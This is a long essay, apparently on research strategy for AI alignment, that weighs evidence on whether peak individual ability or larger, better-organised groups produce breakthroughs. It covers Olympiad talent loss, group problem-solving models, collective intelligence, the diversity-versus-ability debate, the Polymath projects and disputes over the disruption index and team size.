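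The difference could arise without any talent being wasted. Students from poorer countries might care less about mathematics and compete mainly to get into a good university, or they might have trained harder to reach the same score. Some may do valuable work elsewhere, although Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists' jobs and did not find that those from poorer countries were more likely to be in other academic fields or in visible posts in industry. Poorer universities and the need to earn money sooner seem likely to explain part of the difference, but the data can't show how much.

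To estimate what mathematics loses, they multiplied each group's shortfall in publications by its share of the participants:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10.

The three terms stand for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. If participants from all these countries were as productive as those from rich countries, the whole group's publications would rise by about 10% and its citations by 17%.

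This evidence covers only teenagers who reached the Olympiad. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medallists. Each country can send only six students, whatever its population, so these shares don't measure talent per head. But Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, each with more than 20 million people, had never taken part, and some of their teenagers could almost certainly have done well.

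Large gaps exist within rich countries as well. Alex Bell and colleagues found that American children who scored higher in mathematics in third grade, at about age eight, were more likely to patent an invention later. According to Agarwal and Gaule, they also found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama.

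The tenfold gap covers all American children, so some of it may reflect differences in skill already present by third grade. The Olympiad comparison is between students with the same score, who have already overcome many of the obstacles, so Agarwal and Gaule regard their estimate as a lower bound on the effect of coming from a poor country.

People with equal scores fare differently depending on where they come from, so ability is not the only thing in short supply. Some discoveries are evidently missing only because people who could have made them lacked a scholarship, a supervisor or a visa. People who could use that help are alive now, and a teenager with a gold medal could be doing research within ten years, well before any enhanced child could.

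The same studies also support the view that intelligence is the bottleneck. They imply that finding able people is worthwhile because ability matters so much, and a field that recruited all of them would still be limited by the ablest person alive. Nobody has shown that extra support would close the gap. In an article for the IMF (2025), Agarwal asked funders to track what happens to the teenagers they help, because programmes can seem promising and still change little. A 17% rise in citations from a group this able would be valuable, but it isn't obviously enough to solve a problem that nobody has solved yet.

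### From test scores to enhancement

These studies cover people far below the level that Benson-Tilsen wants to reach. The top 1 in 10,000 starts about 3.7 SDs above the mean, and he proposes 7, which is almost as far above that cutoff as the cutoff is above the average person. Over that range, discovery might keep rising with ability at the same rate, rise faster or level off. Some of the SMPY children got the highest possible SAT score at age 12, so even that test could not rank the most able of them.

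We also can't read the effect of raising ability directly from a correlation with test scores. In the IMO data, 11 extra points go with about 60% more citations. If half of that difference, measured in logarithms, comes from family, teaching and interest in mathematics, which enhancement wouldn't change, an enhancement equivalent to 11 points would bring only about 27% more citations. The true share could be much smaller or larger than half. To find out, researchers would have to raise some people's ability and leave others' unchanged, and nobody has done that at this level.

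Some of these studies count papers, patents or citations, but most papers and patents are not breakthroughs, and a researcher can collect hundreds of citations for a useful but minor method. Major prizes are closer to what alignment needs, but committees award them in fields where experts can eventually agree on who was right. None of the studies measured whether abler people are better at knowing that an untested idea is right, which is the ability Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on. Winning prizes doesn't require it, since a person could win several with only one good idea in ten, as long as experiments or colleagues weeded out the bad ones.

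Prizes give a rough estimate of how many people of lower ability it takes to match one person of higher ability. In the 2024 figures, one in 56 IMO gold medallists won a major prize, compared with one in 862 Caltech graduates, so about 15 Caltech graduates won as many prizes, on average, as one gold medallist. Many of the graduates never tried to become scientists, so the number would probably be smaller among people who did. If alignment is like the problems that win prizes, a funder who can't find another gold medallist can instead hire more people of slightly lower ability.

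However, committees give prizes only for problems that someone has solved, so the data exclude any problems that no number of Caltech graduates, and perhaps no living gold medallist, could solve. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment, under present conditions, is one of these problems. The prize figures neither support nor refute that belief.

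## When a group solves what its best member cannot

In the prize figures, about 15 Caltech graduates did as well as one Olympiad gold medallist. This is one rate at which more people can make up for lower ability, but the rate depends on how a group combines its members' work.

If only the ablest member counts, adding people is a poor substitute for raising everyone's ability. A field of 1,000 random recruits would have to grow about fiftyfold to match a gain of one standard deviation for everyone. Larger groups would have to grow by a larger factor, from about 11 times for a group of ten to about 27 times for a group of 100 and more than 90 times for a group of 10,000. A recruiter who knows where to look can do much better than random selection, but each further improvement will still be harder than the last.

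These figures show how able the best member will be. They don't show whether the group will solve anything. In 1955 the psychologist Irving Lorge and the statistician Herbert Solomon proposed a simple model for puzzles whose answer is obvious once somebody has it. Suppose that n people work independently and each has a chance p of finding the answer. The group fails only if everyone fails, so its chance of success is

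1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 100 has a 63% chance that at least one of them will solve it. If each person's chance is 0.01%, the same group has a 1% chance, and it would take 10,000 people to reach 63%. As long as each person's chance is above zero, enough people can make up for any lack of ability, although the number needed may exceed the world's population.

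The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone in a field shares a mistaken belief that prevents them from solving the problem. If they do share it, p is zero, so recruiting more people with the same training can never raise the field's chance of success above 50%. One outsider without the mistaken belief could then raise that chance more than thousands of further recruits.

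In this model a group never solves a problem that all its members would have failed to solve alone. It only has more chances that one of them will succeed. Lorge and Solomon also had a second model, in which a problem has several stages and the group gets through each stage if at least one member can. Suppose there are four stages and each person has a 10% chance at each. Someone working alone gets through all four with a chance of 0.1^4, which is 0.01%, and 100 people working separately have about a 1% chance, as before. But if they share every finished stage, their chance is

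(1 − 0.9^100)^4,

or about 99.99%. Two problems can look equally hopeless to one person, yet 100 people will almost certainly solve one and almost certainly fail at the other.

To work this way, a group has to know what the stages are and notice when it has finished one. If Africa is right that much of alignment still lacks precise questions, nobody can yet divide that part into stages. Working out the stages might itself be a single step that depends on one person's insight.

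### When nobody can check the answer

Both models assume that people recognise a correct answer when they see it. Suppose instead that each person has a 1% chance of proposing the right answer, a 20% chance of confidently proposing a wrong one, and otherwise proposes nothing. On average, 100 people will produce one right proposal and 20 wrong ones. If they can't tell which is right and pick one at random, they will be right about 5% of the time. A thousand people would produce ten right proposals and 200 wrong ones, so their chance of picking a right one would still be about 5%.

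A large enough group can make up for lower ability when its members can check answers, even if the number of people needed is absurd. The case for peak ability is hardest to rebut when they can't. No number of recruits can then replace ability, because each one adds right and wrong proposals in the same proportion. The group then improves only if it includes a different kind of person. Someone with a 10% chance of a right answer and a 1% chance of a confident wrong one will be right in 10 out of 11 proposals, or 91%. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would be like this.

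That person is more likely than today's researchers to find the right answer and less likely to be confident in a wrong one. The second difference matters more in this example. If she had ten times their chance of finding the answer but was just as prone to false confidence, her proposals would be right only a third of the time. If she had no better chance of finding it but made confident mistakes only 1% of the time, they would be right half the time. So the argument depends most on people knowing when they don't have an answer, which raising IQ may or may not help them do.

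A group could also look for the answer that most often recurs. If there is one right answer and hardly any two people make the same mistake, the right answer will stand out in a large enough group, because about 100 people in 10,000 will give it. This method fails when a mistake is common, because an error shared by 5% of researchers would get 500 votes, compared with about 100 for the right answer.

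Most fields have partial checks, which weaken the argument for peak ability. Suppose there is one right proposal for every 20 wrong ones, and a test passes 90% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones. Each independent test that a proposal passes triples the odds that it is right. A proposal that passes one test has a 13% chance of being right, which rises to 57% after three tests and 92% after five.

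The number of people matters again here, because five tests would wrongly reject about 41% of the right proposals, so a group needs to start with several. A field of 1,000 people would have about ten right proposals. About six of those would survive the tests, along with fewer than one of the 200 wrong ones on average. In a group of 100, the same tests would often leave no proposals.

All this depends on the tests catching different faults. If one wrong proposal in 20 has a flaw that none of the tests can reveal, there will be about one undetectable wrong proposal for every right one, so a proposal that passes every test will be right at most about half the time. In alignment, an obvious candidate is a flaw that appears only in systems far more capable than any that researchers can test. People have good reason to want more researchers and more checks if they expect few such flaws, but to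 doubt that either will be enough if they expect many.

### Small groups on problems with a right answer

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues tested whether people who work together can do better than the best of them would alone. Ten letters, A to J, stood for the ten digits in an order the solvers did not know. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation such as A + B, received the answer in letters, guessed at the code and learned whether their guess was correct. For example, if the answer to A + B is DG, D must be 1, because two different digits never add up to more than 17.

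Groups of three, four and five people needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, partly because the groups proposed more complex equations. Under the first Lorge–Solomon model, groups could only have matched the best individual, so their members must have been combining ideas or correcting each other. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006), groups of three also beat the best individuals on another kind of arithmetic puzzle written in letters.

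Laughlin's groups of five did no better than his groups of three, though, and pairs did no better than two people working separately, Scientific American reported. Perhaps the puzzle was too small to give five people enough to do. Published research may have a similar limit. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in more than 140,000 papers that citations first rise and then fall as more of a team's members help to conceive the experiments.

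Laughlin's solvers also learned on every trial whether they were right, which alignment researchers rarely do. *The more the merrier?* studies problems closer to theirs, using nominal groups, in which people work separately and their answers are then combined. Large groups were not necessarily better on complex problems whose answers were hard to show to be correct, and the paper's title suggests that adding people may make decisions worse.

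How a group organizes its work also matters. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared two arrangements. In one, people worked separately and the group kept the best solution, much as in the first Lorge–Solomon model. In the other, each person started from the previous person's solution. Which arrangement did better depended on how skilled the people were and how complex the problem was. A funder who puts 50 people on a problem therefore can't assume that they will do better by collaborating closely than by working separately.

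Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a set of experiments in which groups estimated unknown quantities. Half the groups watched a short video with instructions to break the question into smaller estimates. They did better than the other groups by 0.26 SD, which puts the average instructed group ahead of about 60% of the rest. People who tried the method on their own did not get the same benefit. The gain is modest, but it took only a short video and did not require more intelligent members.

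### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists attribute to general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or c.

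Each group then played checkers against a computer. The checkers scores had a correlation of 0.52 with c, 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the most intelligent member's intelligence. The last two correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its final task was to design a building with limited materials under strict rules. Among 63 people who did this task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among the groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance was 0.18, again not statistically significant.

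Groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes tended to have a higher c, with a correlation of 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. If research teams work the same way, changing how their members talk to each other could be a much easier way to improve a team than making its members more intelligent.

Intelligence may still matter despite these weak correlations. With only 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to 0.47. Group averages also vary less than individual scores. The average IQ of three people chosen at random has an SD of 15/√3, or 8.7 points, compared with 15 for individuals. This restricted range will hide some of the effect of ability, as it does among scientists.

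*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reached almost the opposite conclusion. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. According to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), Bates and Gupta used several items known to be good measures of individual IQ, such as picking the missing shape in a pattern or filling in missing letters. Groups whose members are good at IQ tests would naturally do well on such items.

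Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that c exists. They reanalysed six samples and found that this general factor explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had not tried very hard. Groups that don't try do badly on every task, which would make scores correlate across tasks even if the tasks required no common ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

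Rowe and colleagues then combined the available studies. Across eight samples, c correlated at 0.26 with group performance on a later task, but about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably. Woolley and her associates found c in all their attempts, while independent researchers never fully replicated it.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, c. How members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill and then by who was in the group.

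| Study | Groups | Tasks | Weight of members' ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 groups of two to five | Puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiation | Correlation of 0.15 between average intelligence and c |
| Bates and Gupta | 106 groups of two to four | Patterns, word puzzles and similar test items | About 80% of the differences between groups |
| Rowe and colleagues | 366 groups from five samples | Checkers, design, exams, survival and business exercises | Correlation of 0.06 between average IQ and performance |
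| Riedl and colleagues | 1,356 groups from 22 studies | Many, mostly short | Less than the way members worked together |

Rowe and colleagues also mention three earlier meta-analyses of groups in general, not just those in studies of c. These found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance, well above Rowe and colleagues' own 0.06, so the lowest figures aren't conclusive.

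Riedl and colleagues' ranking also has weaknesses. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so the ranking is not an independent check. Researchers can observe how a group works together only while it does a task, so some of what they count as good collaboration may just be a sign that the group is already doing well. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) later analyzed the same 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found three separate components under the general factor, for memory, attention and reasoning.

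*High-performing teams*, a smaller experiment with 85 students, found no link between a group's intelligence and how members took turns, how well they read emotions or what share of them were women. It did find a moderate link with how conscientious the members were. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

How group members work together probably matters, and how much their intelligence matters depends heavily on the task. But most of these groups spent at most a few hours on exercises that someone else had set and could score. Their results don't show whether good teamwork would let 20 able mathematicians do what otherwise only an exceptional one could do over several years.

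### Can a varied group beat a group of the ablest?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), arguing that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individuals. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains. If they are right, a funder should care less about hiring the ablest researchers and more about hiring people who think differently from one another.

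Hong and Page's simulation has 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value, and the aim is to find the highest. Each solver is a simple program with three step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 3, 8 and 15 checks the point three ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries eight ahead, then 15, and so on until none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by how well they did alone and found that ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten best.

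In her 2014 paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the simulation and the theorem that accompanies it. She reproduced the simulation's result and listed the solvers from one run. Three of the ten best solvers used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. The ten best had only ten different step lengths between them, whereas the ten random solvers had 19 of the possible 20. A team gets stuck only at a point where none of its members' steps leads higher, so the random team had far fewer places to get stuck.

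The theorem is more general, but it rests on strong assumptions:

- No solver ever makes the position worse, and using the same solver twice in a row adds nothing.
- No solver finds the best point from every starting place.
- At any point short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can make a further move.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Thompson showed that the theorem needs one more assumption, that no two points have the same value, and that with it the result is almost trivial. If the third assumption holds, the whole pool working together always reaches the best point. The theorem also allows unlimited copies of each solver. If there are six kinds of solver, 50 drawn at random will very probably include all six, so they will succeed. But if someone draws 10,000 and keeps the best 50, those will very probably all be copies of the single best solver, and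 they do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every kind of solver with a group of identical ones. Page had offered hiring 200 people from thousands of applicants as an application, but an employer never faces that choice.

Thompson also thought that randomness, not diversity, explained the simulation's results. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two solvers' steps position by position, so a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 counted as completely different from one with steps 3, 1, 2. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than the median random team.

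This is a good objection to the measure, but it does not rule out diversity as the explanation. A team of ten can get the highest score on it with only ten different step lengths, no more than the ten best solvers had. The number of different step lengths is a more natural measure of what a team can do, and in Thompson's lists the random team had nearly twice as many as the best solvers. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019 and argued that the dispute depends on how one defines diversity.

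Other researchers have tried to find out when the result holds. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random teams tend to be more varied than teams of experts when a problem has many false peaks and many possible ways to search it. On smoother problems, following the experts makes more sense. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites studies in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability usually mattered more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

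Even the favourable version does not help much with alignment. Every solver in the model can read the value of every point it visits, so the team always knows whether a move is an improvement, and a confident but mistaken solver can never lead the others to a worse point. The third assumption also takes for granted what is in dispute, that somebody in the pool can always take the next step. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that everyone alive gets stuck on some parts of alignment.

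The model does support the more modest point that ten people chosen by the same test may have learned the same tricks, in which case an eleventh adds little. An alignment group that already has several brilliant mathematicians with similar training might gain more from a slightly less brilliant biologist than from another mathematician, if its members can tell when she is right.

### The Polymath projects

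Mathematicians have tried pooling talent on real research problems. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a problem together if they posted every idea as it came to them, however small. The first Polymath project began a few days later and sought a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem says roughly that in a version of noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares must have completed a line. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991, but only with advanced methods from another field.

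Gowers and the writer Michael Nielsen described the outcome in *Nature* later that year. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and by then Gowers was fairly sure they had a proof. The proof held up, and a full paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. Anyone could take part, and at least one schoolteacher made useful contributions, but a small core of professionals did most of the work. They included Terence Tao, whom Colbourn wanted to hire for alignment, so the project did not replace exceptional people with ordinary ones. Gowers or Tao might have found the proof alone, but probably not in 37 days.

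Other Polymath projects stalled. The second, on a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, drew little sustained activity. The fourth, on developing a fast method guaranteed to find large prime numbers, produced only partial results.

The eighth project shows how a group can build on an individual's discovery. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart, the first such proof for any fixed distance. Tao organised a Polymath project to lower the figure, and within months it had reached 4,680. Then James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, found a different method on his own and reached 600. Tao had come up with much the same idea independently. Maynard joined the project, which used the new method to reach 246.

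The improvements suited a group well because Zhang's argument had several separate parts that specialists could work on, and everybody could see whether the number had gone down. The two big advances came from individuals. That fits the view that some steps depend on one person, but it doesn't show that the person has to be the ablest. Few people would have picked Zhang for a team of top mathematicians in 2012. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a biologist and amateur mathematician, made the first progress in decades on a well-known problem about colouring the plane, and a later Polymath project simplified his construction. Both cases support having many people try.

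The fifth project bears most directly on whether a group needs more capable members. In 2010, its participants took up the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns endless lists of plus ones and minus ones. The claim is that, for any such list, you can choose a spacing and add up terms at that spacing (every third term, say) until the total is as far from zero as you like. Participants ran computer searches and showed that it would be enough to prove a related statement about a more orderly kind of list, but then they ran out of ideas.

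Five years later Tao solved it. Uwe Stroinski, a reader of his blog, had suggested that the problem might be connected to Tao's recent work on another question, which built on a breakthrough by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. Tao doubted the connection at first, then saw how to use it. His proof also relied on the simplification from the Polymath project.

Tao took part in 2010 and got stuck along with everyone else, and he was presumably no more intelligent when he solved the problem in 2015. The difference was that two other mathematicians had proved something new and a reader had noticed it might help. Peak ability alone therefore doesn't explain why one of the world's best mathematicians succeeded after dozens of people had failed.

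## Whether large teams or small ones make breakthroughs

Tao's proof has one author, but most scientific papers now have several. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi showed in 2007 that teams were replacing lone researchers across the sciences and that papers by teams attracted more citations. *Synergy, not size* (Zheng and Hou, 2025) reports that the average physics paper had 1.66 authors in 1960 and 7.95 in 2020. Over the same period, the average rose from 2.03 to 5.46 in chemistry, but by only 13% in philosophy.

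The burden of knowledge would explain why researchers need more colleagues, but that doesn't mean large teams make the breakthroughs. They might mostly finish what individuals and small groups have begun. If so, putting many experts into one large alignment team would speed up routine work but do much less to supply missing ideas.

### The disruption index

The best-known evidence for such a division of labour is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. A paper counted as disruptive if later researchers cited it without also citing the work it drew on, and as developing existing work if they cited both.

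The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, puts this into a number:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for one that only disrupts it. If the three counts are 60, 20 and 120, the index is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2, so the paper is mildly disruptive.

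*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. For papers, it dropped by 70 percentile points between one author and fifty. A solo author's paper was as likely as a five-person team's to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their papers.

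The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the data did not cover conference papers. The finding is therefore least certain in the fields closest to AI.

### Do long reference lists explain it?

A long reference list can also lower a paper's score. Suppose the paper in the example above had cited 30 more works. Perhaps 15 of the 60 papers in N_F would also cite one of those works and so move to N_B. Many other papers would cite the added works but not this one, so N_R might rise from 120 to 320. The index would then be (45 − 35)/400, or 0.025, although the paper's contribution had not changed.

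After adjusting for the length of reference lists and some other factors, Alexander Petersen and colleagues found in 2024 that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but attributed it to Petersen's group counting citations for only five years. When they made the same adjustments but counted citations for ten years or more, larger teams were again less disruptive. If researchers take longer to notice small teams' papers, a short count will miss much of those papers' influence.

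In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Princeton researchers Huang and Xie revisited the question using about 47 million papers. They found that the average disruption index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 entries, then stays near zero. When they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any real information about disruption, about 85% of the fall remained, so most of the fall comes from the arithmetic of the index.

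Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until their reference lists had the same distribution of lengths as those of single-author papers. After this, disruption rose with team size whether they counted citations for two years or for thirty, so the objection to short counts doesn't apply here.

They present this as a check on the index, not as proof that adding authors causes disruption. The deletion may also overcorrect, because it removes references only from teams' papers and can remove the one earlier work a paper most depends on. Later papers that cite both the team's paper and that earlier work would then tend to count as evidence of disruption.

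Huang and Xie's averages also complicate their explanation. Among papers from the 1980s with at least five references, single authors listed 24.7 works on average and teams of ten or more listed 22.3. In the 2010s the large teams listed more, 43.1 to 35.8, but both figures lie in the range where the index has flattened out. The explanation could still hold, because single authors write many very short pieces as well as long reviews, and very short reference lists produce the highest scores. But the averages suggest that much of the small-team advantage may come from short pieces by single authors, some of which may hardly count as research.

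Huang and Xie also devised the one-reference disruption index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately, as if that reference were the only one, and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad areas of science and in every decade they show.

To test the new measure, they used six lists of work that experts had recognised as important, including Nobel Prize papers. If you pick one recognised paper and one ordinary paper at random, the new measure ranks the recognised paper higher 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the list. The old index does so 26 to 79% of the time. Its lowest score, on *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, is worse than chance.

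Nobel papers also come from larger teams, averaging 6.45 authors compared with 2.22 for ordinary papers from the same area and decade. A few very large collaborations can distort an average like this, since one paper with 1,000 authors raises the mean of 500 papers by about two. The median would better describe the typical Nobel paper.

### One Nobel paper, two scores

Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, replied to Huang and Xie within weeks. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) illustrates the objection with a paper from 1995. That year one group cooled a gas of rubidium atoms until it formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many atoms share a single quantum state. Soon afterwards Wolfgang Ketterle's group made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics with the leaders of the rubidium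 group.

The sodium paper extended a discovery that someone else had just made. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new measure. The difference comes from its scores against four of its 12 references.

| Reference | Approximate citations | Sodium paper's score against it |
|---|---|---|
| Condensate in rubidium | More than 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Parallel work on lithium | More than 2,000 | −0.04 |
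| A magnetic trap | 350 | +0.89 |
| An optical trap | 150 | +0.96 |

The new measure gives a little-used trapping method the same weight as the discovery that the paper built on. Little-cited references also tend to produce high scores whatever the paper did. If N papers cite the new work, a of those also cite the reference, and b papers cite only the reference, the score is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b).

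Suppose 1,000 papers cite the new work and 200 cite the reference, and all 200 cite both. No paper cites the reference alone, and none uses the new work to replace it, yet the score is (1,000 − 2 × 200)/1,000, or +0.6. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the new work can never produce a negative score. Most references in a typical list are little cited, so a longer list tends to raise the average. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in 9.4 million articles. Huang and Xie acknowledge that their measure rises with list length over much of the range, but they think papers with long lists may really differ from the rest.

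The same arithmetic weakens the test against prizes. Prize-winning papers usually have far more citations than most of the works they cite, so the new measure will rank them highly whether or not they disrupted anything. Lin and colleagues examined 511 Nobel papers. The old index gave 107 of them a negative score, and the new measure gave 106 of those a positive one. The old index ranked Nobel papers above ordinary ones 78% of the time, and the new measure did so 97% of the time. When Lin and colleagues dropped the minus signs from the old index, its figure rose to 89%. More than half of the new measure's advantage therefore disappears once both measures ignore the difference between developing and disrupting. Larger teams also get more citations, which may partly explain why the new measure rises with team size.

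This criticism assumes that the old index was right about the 107 papers. That is easy to believe for the sodium paper, because its history is clear. Nobody seems to have asked physicists or chemists to judge the other 106 without seeing the scores, which would be a fairer way to choose between the measures.

Lin and colleagues then compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. In each group, teams were more likely than single authors to have written one of the 5% most developmental papers, and teams of ten or more were especially likely to have done so. This is good evidence that large teams often develop existing work, and it doesn't depend on differences in the number of references.

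But it doesn't show that small teams disrupt more, because a group can be overrepresented at both ends of the scale. Lin and colleagues found that Nobel papers were three to six times as likely as ordinary papers to be strongly developmental and more than ten times as likely to be highly disruptive. Similarly, if 8% of large teams' papers were among the most developmental 5% of all papers and 7% were among the most disruptive 5%, large teams would produce more than their share of both.

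Lin and colleagues' 2025 paper bears more directly on disruption, because it found that disruption declines on average as teams grow, after adjusting for the length of reference lists. But Huang and Xie found a rise over equally long periods by deleting references. The two groups also disagree about whether the old index depends on list length, since Lin and colleagues see no consistent trend in their sample of journal articles. Both groups would have to run both methods on the same research articles to find out why their results differ. Huang and Xie do not appear to have answered the reply yet.

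Researchers also dispute the index for other reasons. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it to argue that science had become less disruptive. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes the debate that followed. Holst and colleagues pointed out in *Nature* that faulty records can produce part of the measured decline. For example, if a database is missing a paper's references, N_B and N_R are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that his team has refuted the criticism.

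The sodium paper matters more than the choice of index for someone deciding how to organise research. About a fifth of Nobel papers are developmental on the old index, so a breakthrough need not be disruptive. Alignment might need a new idea that makes earlier work obsolete, or a large team to make a promising idea work a hundred times better.

### Who is in the team

Teams of the same size can differ in which members have worked together before. In *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) put team members in the same cluster if a chain of joint papers from the previous five years connected them. A team's structural diversity is its number of clusters divided by its number of members. Six authors from three separate pairs of past collaborators score 3/6, or 0.5, while six who have all worked together score 1/6.

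Among 260 million papers, teams of a given size were more disruptive when they contained more clusters. In Peng and colleagues' model, larger teams are less disruptive on average, but the difference shrinks as diversity rises. Based on their coefficients, it disappears when a team is about 1.8 standard deviations more diverse than average. This is consistent with the explanation given for Hong and Page's simulation results, that people who have learned the same methods tend to get stuck in the same places.

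But the effect is small, and the word "drives" in the title is too strong. The full model, including fields and years, accounts for only 1.4% of the variation between papers. Peng and colleagues counted citations over five years, which Lin and colleagues say is short enough to reverse the apparent effect of team size.

They also looked for a natural experiment. In 2012 the US National Science Foundation made it easier for several institutions to apply together. In the computer science papers it funded, the average number of clusters rose from 2.10 in 2010–2011 to 2.28 in 2012–2013, and disruption also rose. But there was no comparison group, and many of the 2012 and 2013 papers must have come from grants made before the change. Peng and colleagues do not claim that this shows what caused the rise in disruption.

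Zhao and colleagues used authors' own statements of who did what. They found that citations peaked when about 70% of a team had helped to conceive the experiments, while disruption kept falling as that share rose. After adjustment for team size and several other factors, a rise from 20% to 70% went with a drop in disruption of about 2.8 percentile points. Groups that design a study together may settle for ideas nobody objects to, or some authors may share the credit out of politeness. About three-quarters of the papers came from medicine and biomedical research, so the result may not hold in mathematics or computing.

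Newcomers may also help. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) studied 29 million papers and defined a beginner as someone who had never published before. Teams with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive, at every team size and in all 19 disciplines. Large teams are usually less disruptive than small ones, but the gap was smaller when the large teams had many beginners. Beginners also cited work that was less popular, so they may find ideas that others have neglected. This somewhat supports Colbourn's hope that newcomers would bring fresh ideas to alignment.

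The overall correlation was only 0.11, though, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption. Some of that correlation may come from bad data. If a database splits one person's publications between two names, an experienced scientist can look like a beginner. Papers with poor author records may also have incomplete reference lists, which raise their disruption scores.

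Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports on a study of 12.5 million scientists who became less likely to produce disruptive work as they got older. But the disruptive work scientists do early in their careers may not last. An Zeng of Beijing Normal University and his colleagues followed about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years and looked for papers that displaced earlier work without being displaced in turn. The science journalist 王 (2026) reports in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* that the chance of writing such a paper rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years.

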